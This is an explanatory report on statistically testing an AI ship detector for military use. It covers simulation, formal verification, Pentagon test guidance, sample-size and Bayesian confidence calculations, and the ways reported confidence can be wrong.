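Testers can use simulation to try thousands of cases, including fog, which they can't produce on demand, and situations too dangerous or rare to stage. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended starting with simulation and then running real trials to check that the simulated and real systems behave alike in extreme cases.

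Simulated images can mislead testers because a model may respond to details that people ignore. Rendered water can look perfect to an analyst but lack the faint sensor noise that confuses the detector in real images. Testers can find such differences by comparing simulated images with real ones, but only for conditions in which real images exist. The Department of Defense accepts that no method can validate a simulator for conditions without live data if the system's behaviour there may be highly nonlinear.

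Realistic simulation is also expensive. The most faithful kind runs the system's actual software in real time on the intended processors. Testers can save money by combining it with cheaper kinds. For the detector, they could darken and blur existing photographs at almost no cost. Rendering complete scenes with a physical model of light and camera would cost more, and flying real missions would cost much more.

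Suppose the detector misses 8% of ships in 100,000 images with simple alterations. The testers pick 500 of those scenes at random and render them in full. On these 500, the detector misses 9% of ships in the altered images and 14% in the rendered ones. The altered images are too easy by about five percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 8% + 5% = 13%. The large sample reduces the effect of chance, and the small one corrects the bias. This helps if the detector tends to fail on the same scenes in both versions, and it corrects only for effects that the rendering reproduces accurately. If neither version includes salt spray on the lens, the estimate will be too low in any weather that produces spray, and testers need real flights to measure that error.

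### Importance sampling for rare failures

Some failures are so rare that even a large simulation may contain none. For example, the detector might lose a large ship for an entire pass of the drone, almost always when low sun glares off the water behind the ship. If glare occurs on one pass in 1,000 and the detector loses the ship on 2% of those passes, the overall failure rate is about one pass in 50,000 (0.001 × 0.02). If testers simulated 10,000 passes with glare as common as in real use, about ten would have glare, and the testers would most likely see no failure.

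Importance sampling means simulating the dangerous condition far more often than it occurs and then correcting for having done so. The testers give glare to half of the 10,000 passes. They can expect about 100 failures among those 5,000. Because glare is 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, each failure counts as only 1/500 of a failure:

100 × (0.001 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 10,000 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

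The correction depends on the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in real use. If glare actually affects one pass in 200, the true rate is five times as high. The estimate also assumes that the testers chose the right condition. They saw no failures in the 5,000 passes without glare, but at 95% confidence that result only rules out a failure rate above roughly one in 1,700. Ordinary passes could therefore contribute almost 30 times as many failures as glare. The figure of one in 50,000 is justified only if the testers have another reason to believe the detector practically never loses a ship without glare.

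### Proving properties with formal methods

Formal methods can prove that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. For example, testers might check whether a detector still flags the ship in one image when any combination of pixels is made lighter or darker by up to two shades.

One way to answer is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, one unit of a network might compute 2a − b and replace a negative result with zero. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output is between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Software can repeat this calculation through the whole network to get a range for the final score. If the bottom of that range is above the threshold for a flag, the detector flags every permitted variation of the image.

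The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer because the software treats related quantities as if they could vary independently. As a result, it may fail to prove something that is true. Exact methods avoid this by turning the network into a system of constraints and searching for a violation, but they take much longer. The Department of Defense cites Neurify, a tool from 2018 that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Later tools can handle larger networks. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding errors can add up.

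The main limitation of formal methods for the detector is that the property to be proved must be written as mathematics. This is easy for "each pixel changes by at most two shades" but not for "wooden boats in fog", so nobody can prove that the detector finds such boats. Formal methods are more useful for the conventional software around the model. For example, they can show that its parallel processes never block one another, so testers don't have to provoke that fault.

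### Four layers of testing

Most of these methods apply to the model alone, but the navy will use it as part of a larger system. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) published frameworks that divide testing into four layers: the model, the integrated system, people working with the system, and operational use. The layers overlap, and CDAO intends some of the work in each to start early in development and some to continue after release.

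Tests of the model alone are cheap and repeatable. Engineers can run the model on thousands of labelled images overnight, find the combinations of conditions in which it performs poorly, and measure how much small changes in the input alter the output. These tests do not measure how the model will perform on the images it receives from the rest of the system.

Tests of the integrated system add the drone, the camera, the radio link, the computer and the display. The link might compress pictures so much that small boats blur into the waves, or the computer on the drone might need a smaller version of the model that performs worse. CDAO recommends adding components one at a time and testing after each, which makes faults easier to trace. These tests can show that a flag reaches the screen two minutes late, but they can't show how the analyst responds to the delay.

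Tests of people using the system include workload, usability, training and whether users know where the system fails. Testers might find that analysts check unflagged images at 100 an hour but stop checking at 400. These tests need ordinary analysts, because the engineers who built the detector, or a hand-picked crew, would probably do better. Methods for measuring how people and systems work together are less mature than those for measuring models. CDAO found no ready-made measures for how a system's explanations affect its users, or for unexpected behaviour that arises when people and systems interact. Desk exercises also leave out much of what happens on a mission, such as smugglers changing their routes when they notice the drone.

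Operational tests include all of this and can expose problems that nobody thought to plan for. Their weakness is that they involve few trials. Ten flights might pass only three wooden boats, and finding all three would be weak evidence of how well the system would find the next hundred. When the system misses one, testers may not know whether the cause was the light, the radio link or a tired analyst. They then have to go back to testing the model or the integrated system, varying one thing at a time.

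### What the Pentagon requires and advises

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on models trained on labelled examples, such as the detector. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. Testers must define the range of conditions in which forces will use the system, collect evidence, and give a rationale for how the system performs across that whole range. Their plans must prioritize conditions that could push the system outside its expected bounds.

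The manual also separates four sets of data. Developers use a training set to fit the model, a validation set to adjust its settings, and a test set, shared with testers, to assess the finished version. Operational testers keep an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the other three. This set must represent operational conditions, include new kinds of examples, and grow over time.

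These demands can conflict. If testers add many unusual images to see how the detector performs on them, the plain average over the set is no longer the miss rate the navy should expect. Testers can keep the unusual images separate or weight them as in importance sampling. The Department of Defense also suggests measuring which combinations of features are present in a data set and comparing them with those in the operating environment. Before anyone runs a test, this check would show that the detector's data includes no wooden boats at night in fog.

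The department's guidebooks for developmental testers are advisory. Most of the cautions above about averages, interpolation and simulation come from the February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which followed in September, recommends methods including automated searches for outliers and boundaries, formal verification, adversarial testing, and tests that combine real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. It covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control, so it would apply to a drone that changes course to follow whatever a detector flags, but not to a detector that only advises an analyst.

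### How access changes the work

Developers can examine the training data and the inside of the model. If they see that only 12 of their 4,000 photographs of small boats show a night scene, they know which conditions to test first. Nine of the 81 cells combine night with wooden boats, and testing those takes 531 images at 59 per cell. A tester who has never seen the training data has no reason to start with those nine cells and may have to work through all 4,779 images.

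Access to the parameters saves even more effort in a search. A developer can calculate how every pixel affects the detector's score in a single backward pass through the network, and use the result to find the small change that reduces the score most. A tester who can only submit images and read scores has to change one pixel at a time to get the same information. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, that takes 10,001 runs, one for the original image and one for each pixel. Other searches need fewer runs but may miss the worst case.

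A buyer may have only the finished product. She can't feed chosen images to the model, so she has to place real or simulated scenes in front of the camera, and she sees only whether a flag appears. If a flag requires a score of at least 0.5 and the model's score drops from 0.95 to 0.55 as the light fades, a developer who can see the scores knows that a failure is close, but the buyer sees a flag both times.

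Government testers may or may not be able to inspect a model directly. Under the manual, programme managers must give operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organisations are to help write contracts that also secure the trained parameters. But the Department of Defense acknowledges that the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system around it. In those cases, it advises testers to look for typical machine-learning failures, such as sensitivity to small changes, and to rely more on simulation. The most faithful simulation needs the contractor's software, however, so a contract that withholds the software can prevent both direct inspection and the best substitute for it.

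Contractors have commercial reasons to refuse access to their data, especially when they consider their methods of producing artificial training data valuable property. The department suggests asking for bids at several levels of access, so that a programme manager can compare the price of the data with the cost of the extra testing needed without it. The government has to do this before it signs the contract, while it can still choose between suppliers.

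### Recording the limits

At the end, testers sort the conditions in the envelope into those where the evidence supports the claim, those where the detector fell short, and those where they have too little evidence. They might record that by day the detector met the 5% limit for large ships and metal boats, that at night it missed a fifth of all ships, and that nobody collected enough images of wooden boats on rough nights to judge. They should not record an untested condition as a pass just because no one saw a failure there. Developers can summarize the results in a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose and known shortcomings.

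A limit is easiest to use when it follows a simple boundary, such as nightfall. If failures are scattered among good results, the navy may have to exclude a whole condition, including cases where the detector works. Alternatively, software can warn the analyst when an image differs too much from the training data, or when a tiny change to the image would reverse the detector's answer. Testers then have to check that the warnings are reliable.

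Some limits are of little use to an analyst even when testers have measured them well. If she knows that a detector is less reliable at night, she can check every night image herself. Knowing that it tends to miss wooden boats helps her less, because she gets no flag when it misses one and can't tell which images to check.

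## How many tests support how strong a claim

The 59 images per cell in the testers' plan come from a formula that links the number of tests to the strength of the claim. Let p be the detector's miss rate on ship images that testers draw at random from its conditions of use. It finds the ship in one image with probability 1 − p and, if the images are independent, in all of n images with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When p is large, such a clean run is unlikely. Testers look for the value of p that gives it a probability of exactly 5%:

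(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher miss rate, the chance of seeing no misses in n images would be less than 5%, so testers who see none can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/n. To claim a rate below 1%, they need 299 images with no misses.

A claim ten times as strong takes ten times as many images, so a miss rate below 0.1% requires 2,995. Raising the confidence to 99% requires a smaller increase, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and the claim of 1% then takes 459 images. The British nuclear regulator's figures of 46,000 and 7,000 tests come from the same formula, for a claim of one failure in 10,000 at 99% and 50% confidence respectively.

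These numbers apply only if the testers know which images contain ships and one test's result doesn't affect another's. The next section covers tests that are not independent.

### Allowing for some misses

As with the 59-image samples, testers who accept only a clean run will reject some good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.1%, well within a limit of 1%, has a 26% chance of missing at least one ship in 299 images. Testers can permit a few misses if they use more images. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, gives a method that works for any number of failures. With k misses in n images, testers find the p at which the probability of k or fewer misses is 5%. For a claim of 1%, this gives:

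| Misses | Images needed | Observed miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |

If testers permit up to three misses in 773 images (a common approximation gives 775), the detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes 99% of the time. For the engineers' 60 misses in 2,000 images, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3.7%. Their result therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is below the required limit of 5%, but not a claim that it is below 3%.

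Testers have to fix the number of images and permitted misses in advance. Suppose they plan for 299 images, extend the test to 473 after a miss, and keep extending it after each further miss, up to 773. A detector that misses exactly 1% of ships would pass at one of the four stages about 11% of the time, although its chance of passing would be at most 5% if testers used only one row of the table.

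### Two meanings of 95% confidence

In classical statistics, the 95% describes how demanding the test is. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a system that did not meet the claim would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. The true miss rate is a fixed, unknown number, so classical statistics gives no probability that it is below 1%.

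Bayesian statistics gives a probability that the claim is true, because it treats probability as a degree of belief. An assessor first states a prior, which describes how likely she thinks each possible miss rate is before the test. She then uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the results. If she ends with 95% confidence in the claim, she believes there is a 95% chance that the miss rate is below 1%.

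An admiral who hears "95% confidence" will probably understand it in the Bayesian sense, because the decision depends on how likely the detector is to be bad. Suppose suppliers offer the navy 100 detectors, of which 10 miss 0.1% of ships and 90 miss 1%. The testers run each on 299 images and accept those without a miss. On average, about 7.4 of the 10 good detectors and 4.5 of the 90 bad ones pass. Passing gives 95% confidence in the classical sense, but a detector that passes has only a 62% chance of being good. If 90 of the 100 had been good, that chance would have been over 99%.

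Specialists also mix up the two meanings. Darby states that the report uses classical limits, which treat the failure probability as fixed, but defines 90% confidence as a 90% probability that the failure probability lies in a given range. The report's sample sizes are still right. The mistake is easy to make because the two approaches can give almost the same number. An assessor who initially considers every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally likely needs 298 clean images to be 95% sure of the claim, one fewer than the classical test requires. But that prior makes a miss rate above 90% as likely as one below 10%, which few engineers would believe of a detector they had just trained.

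### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior is hard to justify. An assessor may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a detector misses at most one ship in 1,000, but no idea how to divide that 90% among the miss rates below one in 1,000. Statisticians often choose a curve for mathematical convenience. When the tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the shape of that curve.

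Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only the prior belief she can defend. She states her confidence T that the failure probability is at most e, where e is smaller than p, the bound she wants to support. Many prior distributions fit this belief. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the bound p after the test results, so anyone who accepts her belief must be at least that confident.

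For a clean run of n demands, the worst prior follows from two choices. The probability T belongs to failure probabilities between zero and e. A clean run supports these least if they are as high as possible, so all of T goes exactly at e. The remaining 1 − T belongs to values above e. It does the most damage just above p, where the claim is false but a clean run is still fairly likely. Bayes' theorem then gives

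confidence in p ≥ T(1 − e)<sup>n</sup> ÷ [T(1 − e)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − T)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>].

With T = 0.1, e = 0.001, p = 0.01 and n = 299, this is the calculation for the 100 detectors, which again gives 62%.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. An assessor with T = 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs to reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Each clean image multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The odds must slightly more than double, which takes 83 images. With T = 0.1, the assessor starts at 1 to 9, so the odds must grow 171-fold, which takes 569 images.

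The table gives the number of clean images needed for 95% confidence in different claims, with e still at 0.1%.

| Claimed miss rate | Classical test | T = 0.9 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 83 | 569 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 187 | 1,282 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 747 | 5,134 |
| 0.11% | 2,722 | 7,465 | 51,363 |
| below 0.1% | more than 2,995 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

A strong prior reduces the number of images the assessor needs only when her claim is much weaker than the target. When the claim is close to the target, she needs more images than in the classical test, because a detector that misses 0.11% of ships is almost as likely to pass a test with no misses as one that misses 0.1%. She can't support any claim stricter than the target, because under the worst-case prior even the good detectors miss exactly 0.1%.

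The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose the navy wants a single figure for the chance that the detector misses the next ship. With T = 0.9 and no tests yet, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% probability on a detector that misses every ship, so the chance of a miss is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. Someone who reused the prior from the confidence calculation would get 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.2%. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of error always makes the system look better than the evidence justifies.

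In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculated the worst-case failure rate consistent with an expert's confidence in a system. Before any testing, an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 2,000 must allow for a failure on about one in 95. After only 50 demands without a failure, the rate improves to about one in 1,750, because those demands nearly rule out the very bad systems that accounted for most of the worst-case rate.

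### Road deaths

Claims about road deaths need far more evidence. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. If each mile counts as a demand, the formula for a run without failures gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing the same for reported injuries would require 3.9 million miles without one, which the fleet could drive in two months.

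The 275 million miles is a minimum because real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes. If the cars were truly 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they were any safer than human drivers. That would take the 100 cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and they recommended additional methods, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. A company with many thousands of cars could cover these distances much faster, but it would expose the public to the system before it had the evidence.

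Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation for a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, which means about one death in 9.2 billion miles. If an assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the company has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If she is only 10% sure, she needs 476 million miles. Being 90% sure at the start cuts the distance to a quarter of RAND's figure, but the fleet of 100 cars would still need about three years to drive it.

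### After a failure

A single failure can reverse the advantage of a strong prior. The assessor now also has to state a floor, the lowest failure probability she considers possible. The floor can be above zero because even a car with perfect software can crash if a tyre bursts. After a failure, the worst prior may put the good systems at this floor instead of at e. A nearly perfect system would almost never have failed, so the failure is strong evidence that the system is a bad one.

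Suppose the assessor of the ship detector has T = 0.9 and a floor of one miss in 100,000. She needed 83 clean images to support the 1% claim. If the detector misses one ship, she needs 764 images in total, compared with 473 in the classical test.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the distances needed after road deaths, using a floor of one death in 10<sup>15</sup> miles and a prior confidence of 90%. They compared the results with those from two priors that statisticians often use when they have little information.

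| Deaths | Claimed rate per 100 million miles | Common priors | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.95 to 1.15 billion miles | 3.9 billion miles |
| 43 | 0.872 | 6.3 to 6.4 billion miles | 79 billion miles |

They defend the larger figures as in the interest of public safety, because the method makes no hidden optimistic assumptions. But much of the extra distance depends on the floor. With a floor of one death in 10<sup>12</sup> miles, which is also far beyond anything anyone has observed, the distance falls from 79 billion miles to about 45 billion. An assessor who uses the method after a failure should therefore show how her result changes with the floor.

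Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that the number of tests needed can also depend on how much the assessor knows about a failure. They studied a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail to intervene in a dangerous situation or intervene unnecessarily, much as the ship detector can miss a ship or raise a false alarm. As long as the monitor makes no errors, the assessor needs the same number of tests whether or not she separates the two kinds of error.

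After one error, the difference can be very large. If the assessor has set a floor only for the total error rate, she has not ruled out that a good monitor's only errors are unnecessary interventions. Such a monitor would never overlook a danger, so if this one did, her worst-case confidence drops to zero and no later run of successes can restore it. With a separate floor for each kind of error, confidence can recover, but in one example this took about 10<sup>13</sup> further decisions, a thousand times as many as when the assessor knew only that some error had occurred. The method is therefore conservative only for the evidence and model the assessor gives it, and leaving out the type of error can make the result too optimistic.

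### Why tests before use cannot show the lowest failure probabilities

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed why testing cannot establish failure rates as low as aviation's 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour before a system enters service. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure has a t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore has to see a billion failure-free hours first.

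In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated for NASA how long testers would wait to see one failure of a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. The wait would be more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

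A Bayesian faces the same limit whatever prior they choose. In the conservative formula, n failure-free hours multiply the odds in favour of the claim by at most 1/(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 10<sup>−9</sup> and the test lasts 1,000 hours, that factor is 1.000001. Moving from even odds to 19 to 1 would take almost three billion hours, so anyone who is confident in such a claim after a feasible test must have been confident before it.

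Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could justify so strong a belief:

- Developers can find and correct faults during testing, but the returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one military command system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.
- A development method may have a good record. If it has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%.
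- Several teams can write separate versions of a program so that one catches another's errors. If the versions failed independently, their failure probabilities could be multiplied, but experiments found that they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.
- A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining these kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind alone, but they judged that the improvement would be far too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

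Butler and Finelli identified an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would wait only about 1.3 years for a failure at the same level of reliability. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. The ship detector can work through thousands of stored images overnight, but people must first establish which images contain ships, and that often takes longer than running the test.

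Computers have since become much faster, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back after about twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that very large simulated tests had become feasible. They argued that the main doubts in such tests concern the test equipment and the judgement of which answers are correct. For example, if the people who label the detector's test images overlook one ship in 1,000, a million such images cannot support a claim that the detector misses fewer than one in 10,000.

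Littlewood and Strigini also rejected two common readings of their argument. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing, so it isn't fixed at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, as some readers had thought. Others had used the argument to defend certification without a statistical demonstration, on the grounds that nobody could provide one. Littlewood and Strigini thought low confidence was a finding that people should know about before they deploy a system. If the evidence can't support a requirement, society can accept a weaker one, at least at first, or decline to use the system.

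### How much of the answer comes from the prior

An obvious objection to the conservative method's strongest-looking result is that the assessor needs only 69 million miles instead of 275 million because she was already confident, not because she learns more from each mile. She started out 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, so the road tests only had to double her odds. If she had started at 95%, she would have needed no road tests.

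A good record could hardly justify that starting point for cars. Under the rule for development methods, starting at 90% would require eight earlier designs that all met the same target. Showing with 95% confidence that even one of those designs had met it would require its cars to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues suggest other grounds, such as simulation and a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They think assessors can reasonably argue for beliefs of this form, but they do not say so for a target as strict as the one in their example.

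The objection is weaker for the ship detector, where the target is one miss in 1,000, because the developers could test each of eight earlier detectors on 2,995 images. They would still have to argue that the new detector resembles the old ones.

The main defence of the method is that it makes its dependence on prior belief explicit. The assessor has to state T and e, and a regulator who disagrees can repeat the calculation with other values. If T falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the number of clean images needed rises from 83 to 173. With a conventional prior, the equivalent assumption is part of the shape of a curve, and a regulator may not notice it. The assessor also can't use a long clean record to support a claim stricter than e, so a supplier who wants to make such a claim has to state and defend a stricter target.

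This restriction can be excessive. With a target of 0.1%, a million images processed without an error would not support a claim of 0.05%, although a classical test would support one of 0.0003%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a real expert would change her mind after so many successes. They suggest allowing for some chance that the system has no faults, which removes the limit. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but not for a detector that has already missed ships.

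A stated belief can still be wrong, and a supplier has a reason to state a high T. The assessor should therefore be independent of the supplier and fix T and e before seeing the test results. Independent experts may still disagree, as they did over the software in the main protection system of the Sizewell B reactor. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, so the parties reviewed the safety case for the whole plant. They found that at most one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because they could claim more for the simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, mostly on evidence about the software's development and analysis of its code. Extensive statistical testing supported that figure with high confidence only after they had licensed the reactor.

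## Why the confidence figure can be wrong

The formulas behind a figure such as 95% confidence assume that the tests are independent, that they match the mix of cases in real use, that every label is right, and that nobody used the results to choose or improve the system. If one of these assumptions fails, the true miss rate can be far above the reported bound, and more tests of the same kind often don't help.

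### Images from the same flight

Suppose the detector finds the ship in each of 1,000 images. If the images are independent, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.3% of ships. But these images come from only 20 flights, with 50 from each. Images from one flight share the same weather, the same camera settings and often the same ships, so a detector that succeeds on one image will probably succeed on the others from that flight.

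Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results from the same flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if the detector always finds every ship on a flight or misses every one. For a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction gives an effective number of images of

1,000 ÷ [1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2] ≈ 93.

With 93 independent images, testers can claim only that the miss rate is below about 3.2%, which is ten times weaker. Taking ten images from each of 100 flights would be better, because those 1,000 images would provide as much information as about 357 independent ones.

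Testers rarely know the correlation precisely. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) therefore advises basing the sample size on the number of independent units, which here is 20 flights. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains many questions built from the same rules. Its correlation of about 0.9 reduces its effective size to around 130 questions, which is a fortieth of the actual number and too few to separate the three leading models.

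The correction is also approximate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each flight has its own miss rate, drawn from a smooth curve. For the navy's 1,000 images, that model gives a bound of about 1.4%. If the detector instead missed over a fifth of ships on one flight in seven and none on the others, the correlation would still be about 0.2, but the bound would be 3.1%. The navy can't tell which description is right from twenty flights without a miss.

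### When a long clean record stops helping

An assessor may not know whether the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this case with two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that it fails if the previous one failed. If the tests are independent, the two are equal. If the second probability is 1, every later test has the same result as the first. A detector that misses 1% of ships would then have a 99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

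No real detector behaves like this, but a test can if its images are all easy or its scoring software fails to register misses. The table applies the method to the assessor from the previous section, who is 90% sure that the detector misses at most 0.1% of ships and wants to support a claim that it misses at most 1%. In the last column, she also allows a 1% chance that the results are positively correlated.

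| Images without a miss | Confidence if certain of independence | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 83 | 95% | 94.4% |
| 450 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 92.5% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

Her confidence rises at first but then falls towards zero because the longer the clean record, the more likely it is that something is wrong with the test. A detector that misses one ship in 1,000 has only about a 0.005% chance of finding every ship in 10,000 images, but a test that cannot register misses would show a perfect record every time.

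In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao give an example with 100,000 tests and no failures. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0047%. If she allows just a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, she can claim only that it is below 10%.

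The fall in confidence comes partly from the worst-case prior, which leaves out much better detectors that could also explain a record without failures. For a system that might have no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. A few failures can help because they rule out perfect correlation, but the assessor then needs many more successful tests.

The main remedy is to gather evidence about the test itself. For example, testers could insert images they know the detector misses and check that the software counts the misses. The model links each test only to the one before it, so it can't represent failures that return every winter.

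### Records that omit the type of error

Logs from real use often record that an error occurred but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found with the driving monitor that when this distinction is missing, even conservative Bayesian inference can give overly optimistic results.

Let f be the probability of a false alarm on an image, and s the probability of a missed ship. Every image now counts as a demand, whether or not it contains a ship. The chance of one error at a given point in a run of n images, with no others, is

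(f + s)(1 − f − s)<sup>n−1</sup>.

If the log shows that the error was a miss, the first factor is just s.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the total error rate is at most 0.1%, and wants 95% confidence that it is below 0.11%. She also assumes that neither type of error is rarer than one in 100,000 images. If there are no errors, she needs about 7,500 images. One error raises the total she needs to about 8,400 if she doesn't know its type, and to about 54,300 if she knows it was a miss.

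The difference arises because nearly all of a good detector's errors could be false alarms, so a miss is strong evidence that the detector is not a good one. A log that records only "one error" doesn't show which kind of error it was. The thousandfold difference for the driving monitor arose in the same way, after about 900 billion decisions without an error.

Salako and Muhammad also give a correction, in which the assessor calculates her confidence for every way the errors could divide between the two types and uses the lowest result. With two errors, she would consider two misses, two false alarms, and one of each. The correction requires a defensible minimum rate for each type, because otherwise the lowest result is zero. It also doesn't cover wrong labels or uncertain error counts. It is better to log each error's type, software version, conditions and input while that information is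 still available.

### A different mix of conditions

A miss rate also depends on the operational profile. The table shows one set of test results and the mix of ships in two theatres, or areas of operation.

| Condition | Ship images | Missed | Miss rate | Share in a shipping lane | Share on a smuggling coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ship by day | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 70% | 20% |
| Small boat by day | 400 | 16 | 4% | 10% | 30% |
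| Large ship at night | 400 | 20 | 5% | 18% | 10% |
| Small boat at night | 200 | 60 | 30% | 2% | 40% |

The miss rate over all 2,000 images is about 5.1%. To estimate the rate in each theatre, testers multiply each condition's miss rate by that condition's share there and add the results. This gives about 2.3% in the shipping lane, which is within a 5% limit, and 13.8% on the smuggling coast, which is far above it.

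This correction is simple if the navy knows the shares. It should take them from radar or patrol records, because the detector's own flags leave out the boats it misses. If the shares are uncertain, testers can calculate how much they affect the miss rate. For example, moving ten percentage points from large ships by day to small boats at night adds about three points. If nobody knows the shares, the only estimate that covers every possible mix is the worst miss rate, 30%. Testers also need to recalculate the confidence bound, because most of the uncertainty for the smuggling coast comes from 200 images.

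Reweighting also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the miss rate within each condition is the same everywhere. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested a standard detector on aerial photographs from mountain searches. They set its threshold at one location to produce a chosen number of false alarms. At new locations, it produced 1.7 times that number in one run and more than three times in another. Testers cannot reweight for unmeasured differences between places, or for smugglers who start sailing at night after learning that the detector works badly then.

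### Wrong labels and missing outcomes

Test results depend on each image being labelled correctly. Suppose 1,000 images each contain one ship, but the people labelling them overlook 20 of the ships, mostly small boats in haze. The detector misses 15 of those 20 and 30 of the other 980. Testers will report a miss rate of 30 out of 980, or 3.1%, when the true rate is 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5%. They will also count the five overlooked ships that the detector found as false alarms.

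Testers can estimate the labelling error by checking a random sample of labels against a better source, such as radar or sharper photographs. Asking the same labeller again is much less useful. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined AI models that judge whether answers are correct. Ten judgements by the same model carried about as much information as one or two independent judgements, and ten more added almost nothing. The paper proposes a statistical correction that treats the true label as unknown.

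When there are no reliable labels, testers can run several detectors on the same images and inspect the ones where the detectors disagree. This finds a fault only if at least one detector gives a different output (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023, *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*), so it can't reveal a boat that every detector misses.

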